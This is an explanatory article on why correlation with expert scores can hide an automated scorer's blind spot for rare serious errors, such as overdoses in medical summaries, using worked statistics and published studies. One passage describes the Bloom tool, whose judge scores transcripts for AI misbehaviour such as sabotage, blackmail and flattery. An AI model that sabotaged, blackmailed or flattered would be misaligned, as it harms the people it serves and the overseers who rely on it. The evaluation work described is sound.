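# Agreement and correlation in validating automated scorers for rare serious errors

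## Automated scorers and what their validation has to show

An automated scorer is a program that assigns a score or label to an output, such as a mark out of five for a summary, "relevant" or "irrelevant" for a search result, or "safe" or "unsafe" for a piece of medical advice. Older scorers of machine-written text mostly counted the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE are the best known of these, and a summary that states the wrong dose can score well on both if the rest of its wording matches the reference. In the last few years, researchers have turned to large language models (LLMs) instead. They give the model an output and instructions for judging it, and the model returns a verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

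Automated scorers are attractive mostly because expert time is expensive. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested an LLM judge on a task that took physicians about ten minutes per document; the judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in medicine, describe a fact-checking study in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, which is too much work to repeat each time a developer updates a model.

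A cheap automated score is useful only if it can replace an expert's. Researchers therefore compare the two on a sample, and they often declare the scorer valid if the scores correlate well. But a good correlation doesn't establish that the scorer will catch rare, serious errors unless several further assumptions hold.

### How researchers set up and validate a judge

Croxford and colleagues worked with summaries that language models had written from a patient's earlier visits, for a clinician about to see that patient again. Their prompt gave the judge the original notes, the summary and a rubric describing what earns each mark on nine attributes, including whether the summary is accurate, thorough, succinct and well organised. Eight attributes are scored from 1 to 5, and the ninth, whether the language is stigmatizing, is scored yes or no. The prompt for the best-performing judge, OpenAI's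 o3-mini, also included five worked examples.

The output is a set of marks with reasons. o3-mini gave one summary a 2 for synthesis, with the stated reason that the summary grouped its assertions loosely and set no priorities for the emergency doctor who would read it. The physicians' median mark was also 2, but GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave it a 5.

To find out how typical such matches are, researchers need a validation sample, a set of outputs that each have both an automated score and an expert score, meaning a score or label given by a qualified person. Croxford and colleagues had 200 summaries scored by physicians. They used 160 to develop and train their judges and kept 40 for the test, in which they compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge. Their main statistic, used to measure agreement, was the intraclass correlation coefficient,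 which approaches 1 as two sets of scores come closer to matching. It was 0.818, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.772 to 0.854.

Most validations of LLM judges, whatever the subject, take a sample, collect two sets of scores for it, and report one number for how well the two sets correspond. What can be concluded from that number depends on how the scorer will be used.

### Three uses of the same scores

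Some people use automated scorers to rank systems. A hospital choosing between two summarising programs, for example, needs to know which is better, and the exact scores hardly matter. Others use them to estimate average quality. A developer who announces that 3% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe needs scores with accurate values as well as the correct order, though errors on individual answers may cancel out.

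Some people use a scorer to catch individual outputs that contain a serious error before they reach anyone, so the scorer has to be right about each output. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studies judges in this role. An AI agent works through a task in a test version of a hospital record system, ordering drugs and laboratory tests, and the judge flags each run as unsafe or not.

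An invented example shows how a scorer can do well at one of these uses and fail at another. Two systems, A and B, each write 1,000 discharge summaries. Experts give A's summaries a 4 and B's a 3, except for ten from each system that contain a tenfold overdose, which get a 1. The scorer matches the experts except that it cannot recognise a wrong dose, so it gives all of A's summaries a 4 and all of B's a 3.

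| | Experts | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Average for system A | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Average for system B | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Overdoses marked down | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The scorer is as good as the experts at choosing between A and B, and its averages are off by a few hundredths of a point. But it is worthless as a safeguard against overdoses, and the first two rows give no sign of this. If the scorer were lenient and added a point to every summary's score, its averages would be off by a full point, but the ranking would still be right and the overdoses would still go through.

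Real scorers show the same split, though less starkly. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) compares LLM judges with people who label search results as relevant or not. The LLM judges marked substantially more documents as relevant than the people did, but they did so for all the search systems alike. The ranking of the systems therefore held up, even though individual labels could differ drastically. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an evaluation of 48 judge set-ups, which similarly found that how well a judge does on single verdicts can differ from how well it ranks systems.

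### Serious errors and how common they are

A serious error is one that makes an output unacceptable whatever its other merits. For example, a discharge summary that contains a tenfold overdose is unacceptable even if it is complete and readable.

Someone still has to decide which errors count as serious. Ghafouri sorted errors into four tiers, using a scale adapted from NCC MERP, an American body that classifies medication errors by the harm they do. The top tier covers errors that could cause permanent harm or death, or make life-sustaining treatment necessary. It includes a dose ten times too high, while a dose ten times too low falls in the next tier down, for temporary harm that needs intervention. A missed magnesium replacement reaches the top tier if the patient's level was below 1.0 mg/dL. A tenfold overdose is a clear case, but the boundary of the category is partly a convention,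 because fixed rules assigned these tiers and no clinician reviewed them.

Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain a serious error. In the invented example it is 1%. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a measured figure from a validation set of 120 responses from clinical language models. Clinicians judged eight of them (6.7%) unsafe by majority vote, while the LLM judge flagged 44%. "Unsafe" may well be a wider category than "serious error", in which case the prevalence of serious errors was even lower than 6.7%.

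This judge fails in the opposite way to the invented one. It flagged all eight errors, so its sensitivity, the share of such errors that a scorer flags, was 100%. But its 44% overstates how often the models gave unsafe answers by a factor of more than six.

Low prevalence also means that even a large validation sample can provide little information about the errors that matter most. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three experts labelled each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and high-severity labels were still rare. Even though Ghafouri deliberately put errors into correct runs, only 12 of the 416 resulting faulty runs were in the top tier.

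### What validation studies publish

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how medical researchers use LLM judges and how they check them. It selected 134 studies published from January 2023 to February 2026 from a search of five databases. The literature is very young, with seven of the studies dating from 2024 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

Researchers tend to choose a statistic according to the form of the verdict. They commonly use Cohen's kappa or an intraclass correlation coefficient for labels and marks on a short scale, Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for continuous scores, and win rates for choices between two outputs. The reviewers concentrated on three widely reported kinds of statistic to make it possible to compare studies.

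| Statistic | What it measures | Studies compared | Lowest and highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of items on which judge and experts give the same verdict | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Pearson's or Spearman's correlation | How closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together | 13 (10 Pearson, 3 Spearman) | 0.40 to 0.94 |

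Li and colleagues warn readers to interpret these correlation and agreement figures separately. Correlation measures whether the judge preserves the relative order of the experts' scores, while agreement measures whether it assigns the same labels. A correlation of 0.8 in one study is therefore not comparable to an agreement rate of 0.8 in another.

Agreement and correlation do not measure how many serious errors a scorer catches. Some of the 134 studies do report this, as recall, sensitivity or false-negative rate. The reviewers stress that missed errors matter especially in safety-critical settings, because they let unsafe outputs through, but they compare judges with experts using the three statistics in the table. Clinical safety and quality was also a rare subject, covered by only five of the 54 studies on clinical decision support.

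A second review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found even less checking. Of the 49 studies it examined, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. None had tested what the reviewers call severity calibration, which means giving the judge known errors that range from minor to life-threatening and seeing whether its scores reflect the difference. This is close to the test that a scorer most needs if it is meant to serve as a safeguard.

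Outside medicine, correlation is often the first test an automated scorer has to pass. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that search engine researchers commonly compare an LLM judge's ranking of systems with the ranking from human labels, and treat a high correlation as evidence that the judge is valid. It argues that this interpretation has significant limitations. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges in two rounds. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 36 judges passed. Because a high correlation alone does not guarantee human-like judgment, the second round compared those 36 by Cohen's kappa, and 27 reached the top tier.

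The invented scorer that cannot detect a wrong dose would have passed the first round comfortably. Its scores on the 2,000 summaries have a correlation of 0.89 with the experts' scores, slightly above the best of the 54 real judges, and match them exactly on 1,980 summaries.

### The argument from correlation to trust

Calling a scorer valid is incomplete without saying what it is valid for. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for work with LLM judges, draws on measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with how numbers represent things like democracy or ability. In measurement theory, a measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the concept they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines assumptions that recur in much-cited papers on LLM judges, adds that researchers have to assess validity in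 context. A scorer may therefore be valid for ranking summarising programs but not have been shown to be valid for guarding against overdoses, even on the same data.

Getting from the published correlation to the guard takes an argument. People seldom write it out, but it needs something like these premises:

1. The scorer's scores correlate with the experts' scores in the validation sample.
2. A scorer whose scores correlate with the experts' gives the same scores as the experts.
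3. A scorer that gives the same scores overall also gives the same scores on outputs with serious errors.
4. The expert scores mark the serious errors.
5. The validation sample holds enough serious errors, and it resembles the outputs that the scorer will meet in use.

Conclusion: users can trust the scorer to catch serious errors.

Premise 1 is the only one that states a correlation result. The others need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with both sets of scores can check premise 2 in an afternoon by comparing the values as well as their order. Checking premise 3 requires examining how the scorer does on only the outputs with serious errors. Premise 4 is about the experts, whose scores serve as the reference standard (what the testers treat as the truth), and it would need checking even if the scorer matched the experts perfectly. Premise 5 depends on how the sample was collected and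 on what happens after the test.

Studies start the argument from different premises. Croxford and colleagues measured agreement from the start, so they do not need premises 1 and 2. They conclude that a judge of this kind can "rapidly identify accurate and safe AI-generated summaries". If this means that the judge can tell which of two programs writes better summaries on average, the 40 test summaries are almost enough to support it. If it means that the judge will pick out the one summary with the overdose in it, it depends on premises 3, 4 and 5.

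## Correlation and what it leaves out

When researchers report that an automated scorer correlates with experts, they usually mean Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Each output has an expert score x and an automated score y. To calculate r, take the distance of each score from its own average (u for the expert score, v for the automated one), multiply the two distances for each output, and add up the products. Dividing by the spread of both sets of scores keeps the result between −1 and 1:

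$$r = \frac{\sum u\,v}{\sqrt{\sum u^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v^2}}$$

An output raises the numerator of r if the experts and the scorer both score it above their own averages or both score it below, and lowers the numerator if one scores it above and the other below. r reaches 1 only if all the outputs lie on a rising straight line when the scorer's scores are plotted against the experts'.

Two other coefficients use only the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on the ranks of the scores. Kendall's coefficient is the share of all pairs of outputs that the experts and the scorer put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.5 means that they agree on the order of 75% of pairs and disagree on 25%.

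Researchers often prefer rank correlations when they doubt that the steps of the scale are equal, since a drop from 5 to 4 for clumsy wording may matter much less than a drop from 2 to 1. But ranks discard the size of the gap, so an answer that could kill the patient can rank last, only one place below an answer that is badly organised.

### What r does not register, and what inflates it

Suppose experts give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a scorer gives them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. All three coefficients are exactly 1, even though the scorer gives a 3 to the answer that the experts put at the bottom of the scale. Adding a constant to every automated score raises the average by the same amount, so each score's distance from the average doesn't change. Multiplying every automated score by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that number, which cancels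 out.

So r doesn't measure leniency. In their review of 134 medical studies, Li and colleagues mention a judge called ExaminerGPT, which marked leniently until its users told it to be stricter. If the new instruction had taken a point off every mark, ExaminerGPT's correlation with human examiners would not have changed. A high r therefore doesn't establish premise 2, that the scorer gives the same scores as the experts. Testing that premise requires a measure of agreement, such as a concordance coefficient, which falls when the levels of the scores differ.

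r also depends on how varied the sample is. Take a scorer that always gives the expert score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the expert scores have a standard deviation of s, then

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.4^2}}$$

When s is 0.5, r is 0.78. It rises to 0.93 when s is 1 and to 0.97 when s is 1.5, although the scorer's errors are equally large in all three cases. Testing the scorer on a mixture of very poor and excellent outputs will therefore give a higher correlation than testing it on the outputs of one decent system, where nearly everything deserves a 3 or a 4. The outputs of one decent system may be closer to what the scorer will see in use.

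### Single outputs and system averages

Researchers can calculate a correlation over single outputs or over each system's average score. The second figure is often much higher because averaging cancels out errors in individual scores.

For example, if the scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the expert scores, r over single outputs is 0.71. Averaging 100 outputs from each system reduces the noise to 0.1. If the systems' expert averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, r over the averages is then 0.95, although the scorer hasn't improved. With only two systems, r over the averages can only be 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), so the invented scorer that missed 20 overdoses but ranked two summarising programs correctly would get an r of 1.

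The two levels can be far apart in machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest at WMT, a machine translation conference. The 2025 contest compared 48 automated scorers with human ratings in 16 language pairs. The organisers measured how often a scorer puts two translations, or two translation systems, in the same order as the human raters, which is close to Kendall's idea.

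Strong LLMs were best at identifying the better translation system. On single segments of text, they fell behind YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three simpler programs that measure how similar a translation is to one written by a human. chrF mostly counts shared strings of characters. The organisers found the segment-level result surprising because trained scorers had done better in recent years, and they say it needs more analysis. Li and colleagues note that LLM judges of clinical summaries have also sometimes correlated with experts less well than BERTScore.

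### A thousand answers, ten of them dangerous

Correlation over single outputs is therefore the more demanding test, but a scorer can do very well on it and still miss every serious error.

Suppose a company validates a scorer on 1,000 answers to medical questions. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and for simplicity the scores can take any value. On 990 ordinary answers, the expert scores have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1. The scorer adds independent noise to the expert scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 (a variance of 0.16), so its scores have the same mean and a variance of 1.16. The other ten answers each contain a serious error. The experts give each of these a 1, but the scorer fails to detect the error and gives each a 4.

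For the 990 ordinary answers alone, the covariance (the average of the products on the top of the formula) is 1. The noise doesn't change this average because the noise is unrelated to the expert scores. So r = 1/√(1 × 1.16) = 0.93.

Adding the ten dangerous answers changes the figures as follows:

- The experts' mean falls from 3.5 to 3.475, and the scorer's rises to 3.505.
- The variance of the expert scores rises to 1.052, because ten of them now lie far below the mean.
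- The variance of the scorer's scores falls slightly, to 1.151.
- The covariance falls to 0.978.

The new correlation is 0.978/√(1.052 × 1.151) = 0.89. This would look excellent in almost any validation study, and it is well above the 0.80 that *Judge's Verdict* required of its judges. But the scorer's sensitivity to serious errors is zero. If it had caught all ten and given each a 1, r would have been 0.93, only 0.04 higher. A validation study reports only one of these two figures, so readers have nothing to compare it with.

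The reason is that r is calculated from sums over all the outputs, and ten outputs contribute only a small part. A missed error has an expert score 2.475 below the mean and an automated score 0.495 above it, so it subtracts about 1.2 from the numerator. A caught error would add about 6.1. For all ten errors the difference comes to about 74, while the 990 ordinary outputs contribute about 990. An output's weight in the formula depends on how far its scores lie from the averages, not on how much harm the error could cause.

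Relying on correlation can lead people to choose the wrong scorer. A rival scorer might catch all ten errors but be less precise on ordinary answers, with noise of 0.6 instead of 0.4. Its r would be 0.86, which is lower than the first scorer's, so a company that picked the scorer with the higher correlation would choose the one that misses all ten errors.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if errors remain as rare. With 10,000 answers and 100 missed errors, r is still 0.89, but its confidence interval is narrower. Here r depends on the share of answers that contain an error. If the scorer misses every error, r is 0.63 when one answer in ten contains an error, which is low enough to notice easily, and 0.92 when one in a thousand does.

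Rank correlation makes the misses even harder to see. If the ordinary scores follow a bell curve, missing the ten errors lowers Spearman's coefficient from 0.92 to 0.90 and Kendall's from 0.76 to 0.74. The ten answers with errors appear in only 2% of the 499,500 pairs used to compute Kendall's coefficient.

### Correlations in published studies

Most real scorers have much lower correlations than the invented one. The 13 healthcare correlations that Li and colleagues compared have a median of 0.69. For r on the ordinary answers to fall to 0.69 in the 1,000-answer example, the scorer's noise would have to grow from 0.4 to about 1.05 points, which is more than the spread of the expert scores.

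The highest figure, 0.94, is for DeepSeek-R1 judging one dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric. GPT-4 reached 0.92 on a task modelled on clinical skills examinations, while GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling responses scored for five subjective aspects of safety. Most of the low figures come from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several dimensions at once.

Some of the highest published correlations come from outside medicine. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators can follow new rules given in the prompt, such as a symbol that stands for rain. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, gives each image a 0, 1 or 2 for following the rule, for keeping the original objects recognisable, and for looking good. To check the judge, five experts rated 100 images from two generators. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.963 for one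 generator and 0.966 for the other, and An and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable alternative to human evaluation.

This is better evidence than a correlation alone because it includes the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts'. That gap was small, between 0.06 and 0.11 points depending on the dimension. But the average gap would also be 0.06 if the judge matched the experts exactly on 97 out of 100 images and gave top marks to three that deserved a 0. The judge also had a human-written hint for each task describing what a correct image should show, which many judges in everyday use don't have.

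An and colleagues then repeated the whole benchmark with a second judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It gave all twelve generators lower overall scores, by 6.4 points out of 100 on average. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, fell from 57.2 to 48.4. Yet the two judges' overall scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the generators. An and colleagues call the two rankings identical in one place and "largely consistent" in another. The second description is correct, because two generators near the bottom, GLM-Image and SeeDream 4.0, change places. Either judge can be used to find the best generator, but the two give different answers about how often the generators obey a rule, and the correlation doesn't show which answer is right.

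The judge in Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, is closer to a safeguard. Bloom generates scenarios meant to draw out a particular kind of misbehaviour from a language model, such as sabotage or blackmail, and the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Spearman's coefficient was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues point out that the Claude models had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

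The 40 transcripts were chosen from across the whole range of scores. This is sensible because a judge needs testing on both mild and severe cases, but a more varied sample also tends to raise the correlation coefficient. The same judge would probably get a lower coefficient on transcripts from a well-behaved model, most of which would score 1 or 2.

With only 40 transcripts, very different judges can get a coefficient of about 0.86. Leaving ties aside, a judge would get 0.86 if it put a typical transcript about six places from its correct rank. A judge that ordered 39 transcripts perfectly but ranked the worst one as the most harmless would get 0.85. The second judge may be better for measuring how common a behaviour is, but it gets the most important transcript completely wrong.

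Gupta and colleagues seem to have been aware of this, because they looked beyond the coefficient. Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or higher, so they cared more about the two ends of the range than about the whole. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the ends. They then read the few transcripts that either Opus 4.1 or the humans had rated low and the other had rated high, and found no systematic error, only causes such as heavy jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour. For validating a safeguard, reading those transcripts is more useful than the correlation of 0.86, though a sample of 40 can't show how often such misses happen.

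### Translation metrics that overlooked numbers and names

Machine translation researchers have found that a metric (their word for an automated scorer) can correlate well with human ratings and still have a serious blind spot. COMET, a leading metric of the early 2020s, was a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, and it correlated with those ratings better than BLEU did. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for errors that COMET failed to penalise.

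They had a translation program produce 100 different translations of each sentence, from German to English or English to German. The metric then compared each translation with all the others, and the program kept the one with the best average score. If a metric barely lowers its score for a certain kind of error, the program will keep translations with that error more often. In one example, most of the evidence indicated that a musician left his band in 1970, but with COMET as the metric, the program kept a translation in which he left in 1980.

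Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the numbers in the winning translations by hand:

| Metric that picked the translation | Share of numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The older metrics, which correlated less well with human ratings, let fewer wrong numbers through. COMET also did worse on people's names. The 2021 version had by far the highest rate of wrong numbers, even though it was trained on ratings that people derive by marking individual errors, which might be expected to make it more sensitive to them. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on synthetic data, which reduced the weakness but didn't eliminate it.

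Some evidence does favor COMET. In a test at WMT in 2021, it mostly preferred a correct human translation to a copy with the numbers swapped. Amrhein and Sennrich reply that a metric seldom has to choose between a perfect translation and a copy with one flaw. Usually each candidate has several flaws, and the metric has to weigh a wrong year against, say, an awkward phrase. They also acknowledge that wrong numbers and names are less common when a program translates normally, without generating 100 samples, so the blind spot may do less harm there. But rarity is not reassuring when the metric is used as a safeguard, because a correlation can stay high while the metric misses errors that are rare.

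Results from the 2025 WMT contest suggest that the general problem remains, though numbers and names are no longer the typical case. Lavie and colleagues list other weaknesses, including high scores for fluent text that has nothing to do with the original. They also ran a separate task in which a program has to mark the exact words that are wrong and say whether each error is minor or major. In their example, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the program has to mark the mistakes, not just give the translation a low score. Automated scorers were still much worse than people at this task, although LLMs came top that year at ranking whole systems.

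In its invitation to submit special test sets, the WMT conference (2025) warns that a fluent translation may be seriously misleading while everything around it looks perfect, and that ordinary evaluation can leave such flaws "hidden in the average".

### Ranking and recalibration

Correlation is still a reasonable statistic when the aim is only to rank systems or tell them apart, which Bloom does well. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. It could for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

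Even for ranking, though, the scorer's misses have to be spread fairly evenly over the systems. Suppose system C makes no serious errors and averages 3.5, while 3% of system D's answers contain an overdose and the rest average 3.55. If experts give the overdoses a 1, D averages 3.47 and ranks below C, but if the scorer gives them a 4, D averages 3.56 and ranks above C.

This can happen without bad luck if developers build their systems around the scorer. Some translation programs generate several candidates and keep the one that an automated metric scores highest, as in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranks programs by automated metrics, warns that its ranking may favour such programs and that the later ranking by human raters will replace it.

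Defenders of correlation can also argue that a constant shift is easy to repair. If a scorer is a point too generous, one can subtract a point, and if its scores are too close together, one can stretch them. The scorer that gave 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 to answers deserving 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 becomes perfect if one doubles its scores and subtracts 5. Statisticians call this recalibration, and a high r means that it will work well on average, because the two sets of scores lie close to a straight line. On this view, correlation leaves out only the errors that are easy to fix.

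However, real shifts are not always constant. When Qwen replaced Gemini as the judge in the image benchmark, Nano Banana Pro's score for following rules fell by 2.5 points out of 100 on tasks with visual rules, but by almost 25 points on tasks whose rules contradicted common sense. Adding back the average difference would leave both scores wrong. Fixing them would require a separate correction for each kind of task, and enough expert scores to calculate each one.

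Recalibration doesn't help with misses on particular outputs. In the 1,000-answer example, the straight line that best predicts the expert score is 0.50 + 0.85 times the automated score, which changes the scores of the ten dangerous answers from 4 to 3.9. A more elaborate curve wouldn't do better, because recalibration always gives the same new score to answers that had the same old one. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66 ordinary answers also score between 3.9 and 4.1, and most of them are good. Lowering every score in this range to 1 would catch the ten overdoses, but it would also give the 66 ordinary answers a 1. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the doses in the answers.

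## Agreement on a numerical scale

Premise 2 of the argument for trusting a scorer is that it gives the same scores as the experts. Testing this requires looking at the differences between the two sets of scores. Medical researchers worked out how to do this long before LLM judges existed, because they needed to compare instruments. A clinic that wants to replace an expensive device with a cheap one needs to know whether the two give the same readings, and researchers used to answer that question by correlating the readings.

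The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman objected to this practice in a statistics journal in 1983, and clinical colleagues suggested that they explain their objection to doctors too. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) called the correlation coefficient "totally inappropriate" for the purpose and proposed a replacement that needs only subtraction and a standard deviation.

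### Limits of agreement

In Bland and Altman's main example, 17 people each blew into a large and a small peak flow meter, a device that measures how fast a person can breathe out. The two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.94. But the meters could differ by about 80 litres a minute for the same person, when most readings were between 400 and 660. They considered this difference unacceptable for clinical use.

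They object to r partly for the reasons given in the previous section: it ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, and it is higher when the sample is more varied. They also point out that a significance test on r is irrelevant, since two methods designed to measure the same thing will almost always be related. It is also hard to translate r into an amount of error. In one study they cite, two ways of estimating a baby's gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, yet babies that one method put at 35 weeks ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

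Their alternative starts by subtracting one reading from the other for each person. The mean of these differences is the bias, which for an automated scorer is its leniency or severity. If s is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% limits of agreement are

$$\bar d - 1.96\,s \quad\text{and}\quad \bar d + 1.96\,s$$

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. The limits are in the units of the original scale, so a doctor can judge whether a difference that large would change a patient's treatment. Bland and Altman call this a matter of judgment and say researchers should ideally decide what difference is tolerable before collecting data. In another of their examples, a new oxygen monitor read slightly low on average, but the limits ran only from −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, so they were happy for it to replace the old method.

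In the previous section's example of 1,000 medical answers, the scorer was precise on 990 ordinary answers but gave a 4 to ten dangerous ones that the experts gave a 1. The automated score minus the expert score has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.50, so the limits of agreement are about −0.95 and 1.01. If the scorer had caught all ten errors, the limits would have been −0.78 and 0.78. A company that had decided in advance to tolerate differences of about a point would accept the scorer either way.

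The ten misses have differences of 3, far outside the limits. But 95% limits are designed to leave about 5% of differences outside, or 50 in a sample of 1,000. Here only about 25 fall outside, made up of the ten misses and about 15 ordinary answers with large random scoring noise.

Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. The plot is much more useful here than the two limits, which don't reveal the ten misses on their own. The differences for ordinary answers form a band around zero, while the misses sit six standard deviations above the mean, where anyone looking at the plot would want to investigate them. All ten have the same scores, so they would overlap and look like a single dot unless the plot showed how many answers each dot stood for. Bland and Altman advise checking a histogram of the differences for long tails too, which would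 reveal the same problem.

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argues that Bland-Altman plots can lead to a wrong conclusion about a measure's validity, and recommends regression instead. The invented scorer shows one way this could happen. Its noise is unrelated to answer quality, but a positive error raises both the difference between the two scores and their average, so the band of ordinary answers slopes gently upwards. The scorer would seem to be about 0.2 points more lenient on answers averaging 5 than on answers averaging 2. This matters for correcting the scorer's leniency. For finding missed overdoses, a scatter plot with a regression line would work just as well, because it also shows every answer separately.

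### The concordance coefficient

Researchers who compare many scorers usually want one number for each. The concordance coefficient, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, is a version of r that falls when the levels or spreads of the scores differ:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

Here s<sub>xy</sub> is the covariance of the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. The coefficient reaches 1 only if every automated score equals the expert score, and when r is positive, the coefficient can't exceed it. The scorer in the previous section that compressed marks of 1 to 5 into the range from 3 to 5 has an r of 1 but a concordance of only 0.57.

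A little algebra turns the same formula into something easier to interpret:

$$\rho_c = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between paired scores}}{\text{average squared difference if the pairs were shuffled}}$$

Shuffling means comparing the expert score for each answer with the automated score for an answer drawn at random. A concordance of 0.89 means that the squared differences between expert and automated scores are, on average, 11% as large as they would be after shuffling.

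The table compares three scorers on the 1,000 answers. The first two are the scorer from the previous section with and without its blind spot. The third catches every serious error but adds a point to each ordinary answer. For simplicity, its scores can go above 5.

| Scorer | r | Concordance | 95% limits of agreement | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, catches the errors | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.78 to 0.78 | 10 of 10 |
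| Precise, misses the errors | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.95 to 1.01 | 0 of 10 |
| A point too generous on ordinary answers, catches the errors | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.19 to 1.79 | 10 of 10 |

Missing every overdose lowers concordance by 0.04, while scoring a point too generously lowers it by 0.28, but recalibration would fix only the generous scorer. Subtracting a point from all its scores would make the ordinary answers right on average and leave the ten dangerous ones at 0, which is clearly not a good score. Scoring every answer just a third of a point too high would lower concordance as much as missing all ten overdoses.

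Squaring the differences gives large errors extra weight, but not enough to offset how rare overdoses are. A missed overdose has a squared difference of 9, compared with an average of 0.16 for an ordinary answer, so it counts as much as 56 ordinary answers, but there are 99 ordinary answers for every overdose. The generous scorer has an average squared difference of 1.16 across all 990 ordinary answers.

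The coefficient ranks the scorers correctly for some purposes. A developer who wants to publish the average quality of a chatbot's answers should prefer the second scorer, whose average is off by 0.03 points, to the third, whose average is off by 0.99. But the coefficient is a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

The limits of agreement are more useful here because they separate leniency from scatter. The third scorer's limits are about as far apart as the first scorer's but shifted upwards, so subtracting a constant from its scores will fix most of the problem. A concordance of 0.65 could just as well come from a scorer with no leniency and a lot of random noise.

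### Intraclass correlations and weighted kappa

Many validation studies report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. There are several versions, which can give very different results on the same scores.

One choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. With two raters, the consistency version for a single rater's scores is

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

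The consistency version of the ICC is Lin's formula without the difference in means, so a constant leniency has no effect on it. The absolute-agreement version includes the difference and, in a large sample, is almost identical to Lin's coefficient. The generous scorer in the table would get an ICC of 0.93 for consistency and 0.65 for absolute agreement.

The other choice is whether the coefficient describes a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. Averages are more reliable, so their coefficient is higher. If the consistency coefficient for single scores is ρ, the coefficient for the average of two raters is 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which turns 0.5 into 0.67. Reporting the coefficient for the average makes sense if two physicians will score every summary and a hospital will use the average of their marks. It makes much less sense when one rater is an automated scorer and the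 other is an expert, because the scorer is meant to work without the expert.

When the scores are whole numbers, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa. Cohen's ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, while the weighted version counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so that confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. It is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}\,(i-j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}\,(i-j)^2}$$

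where o<sub>ij</sub> is the share of outputs to which the experts gave i and the scorer gave j, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the share one would expect if the two assigned their scores independently but used each mark as often as they actually do.

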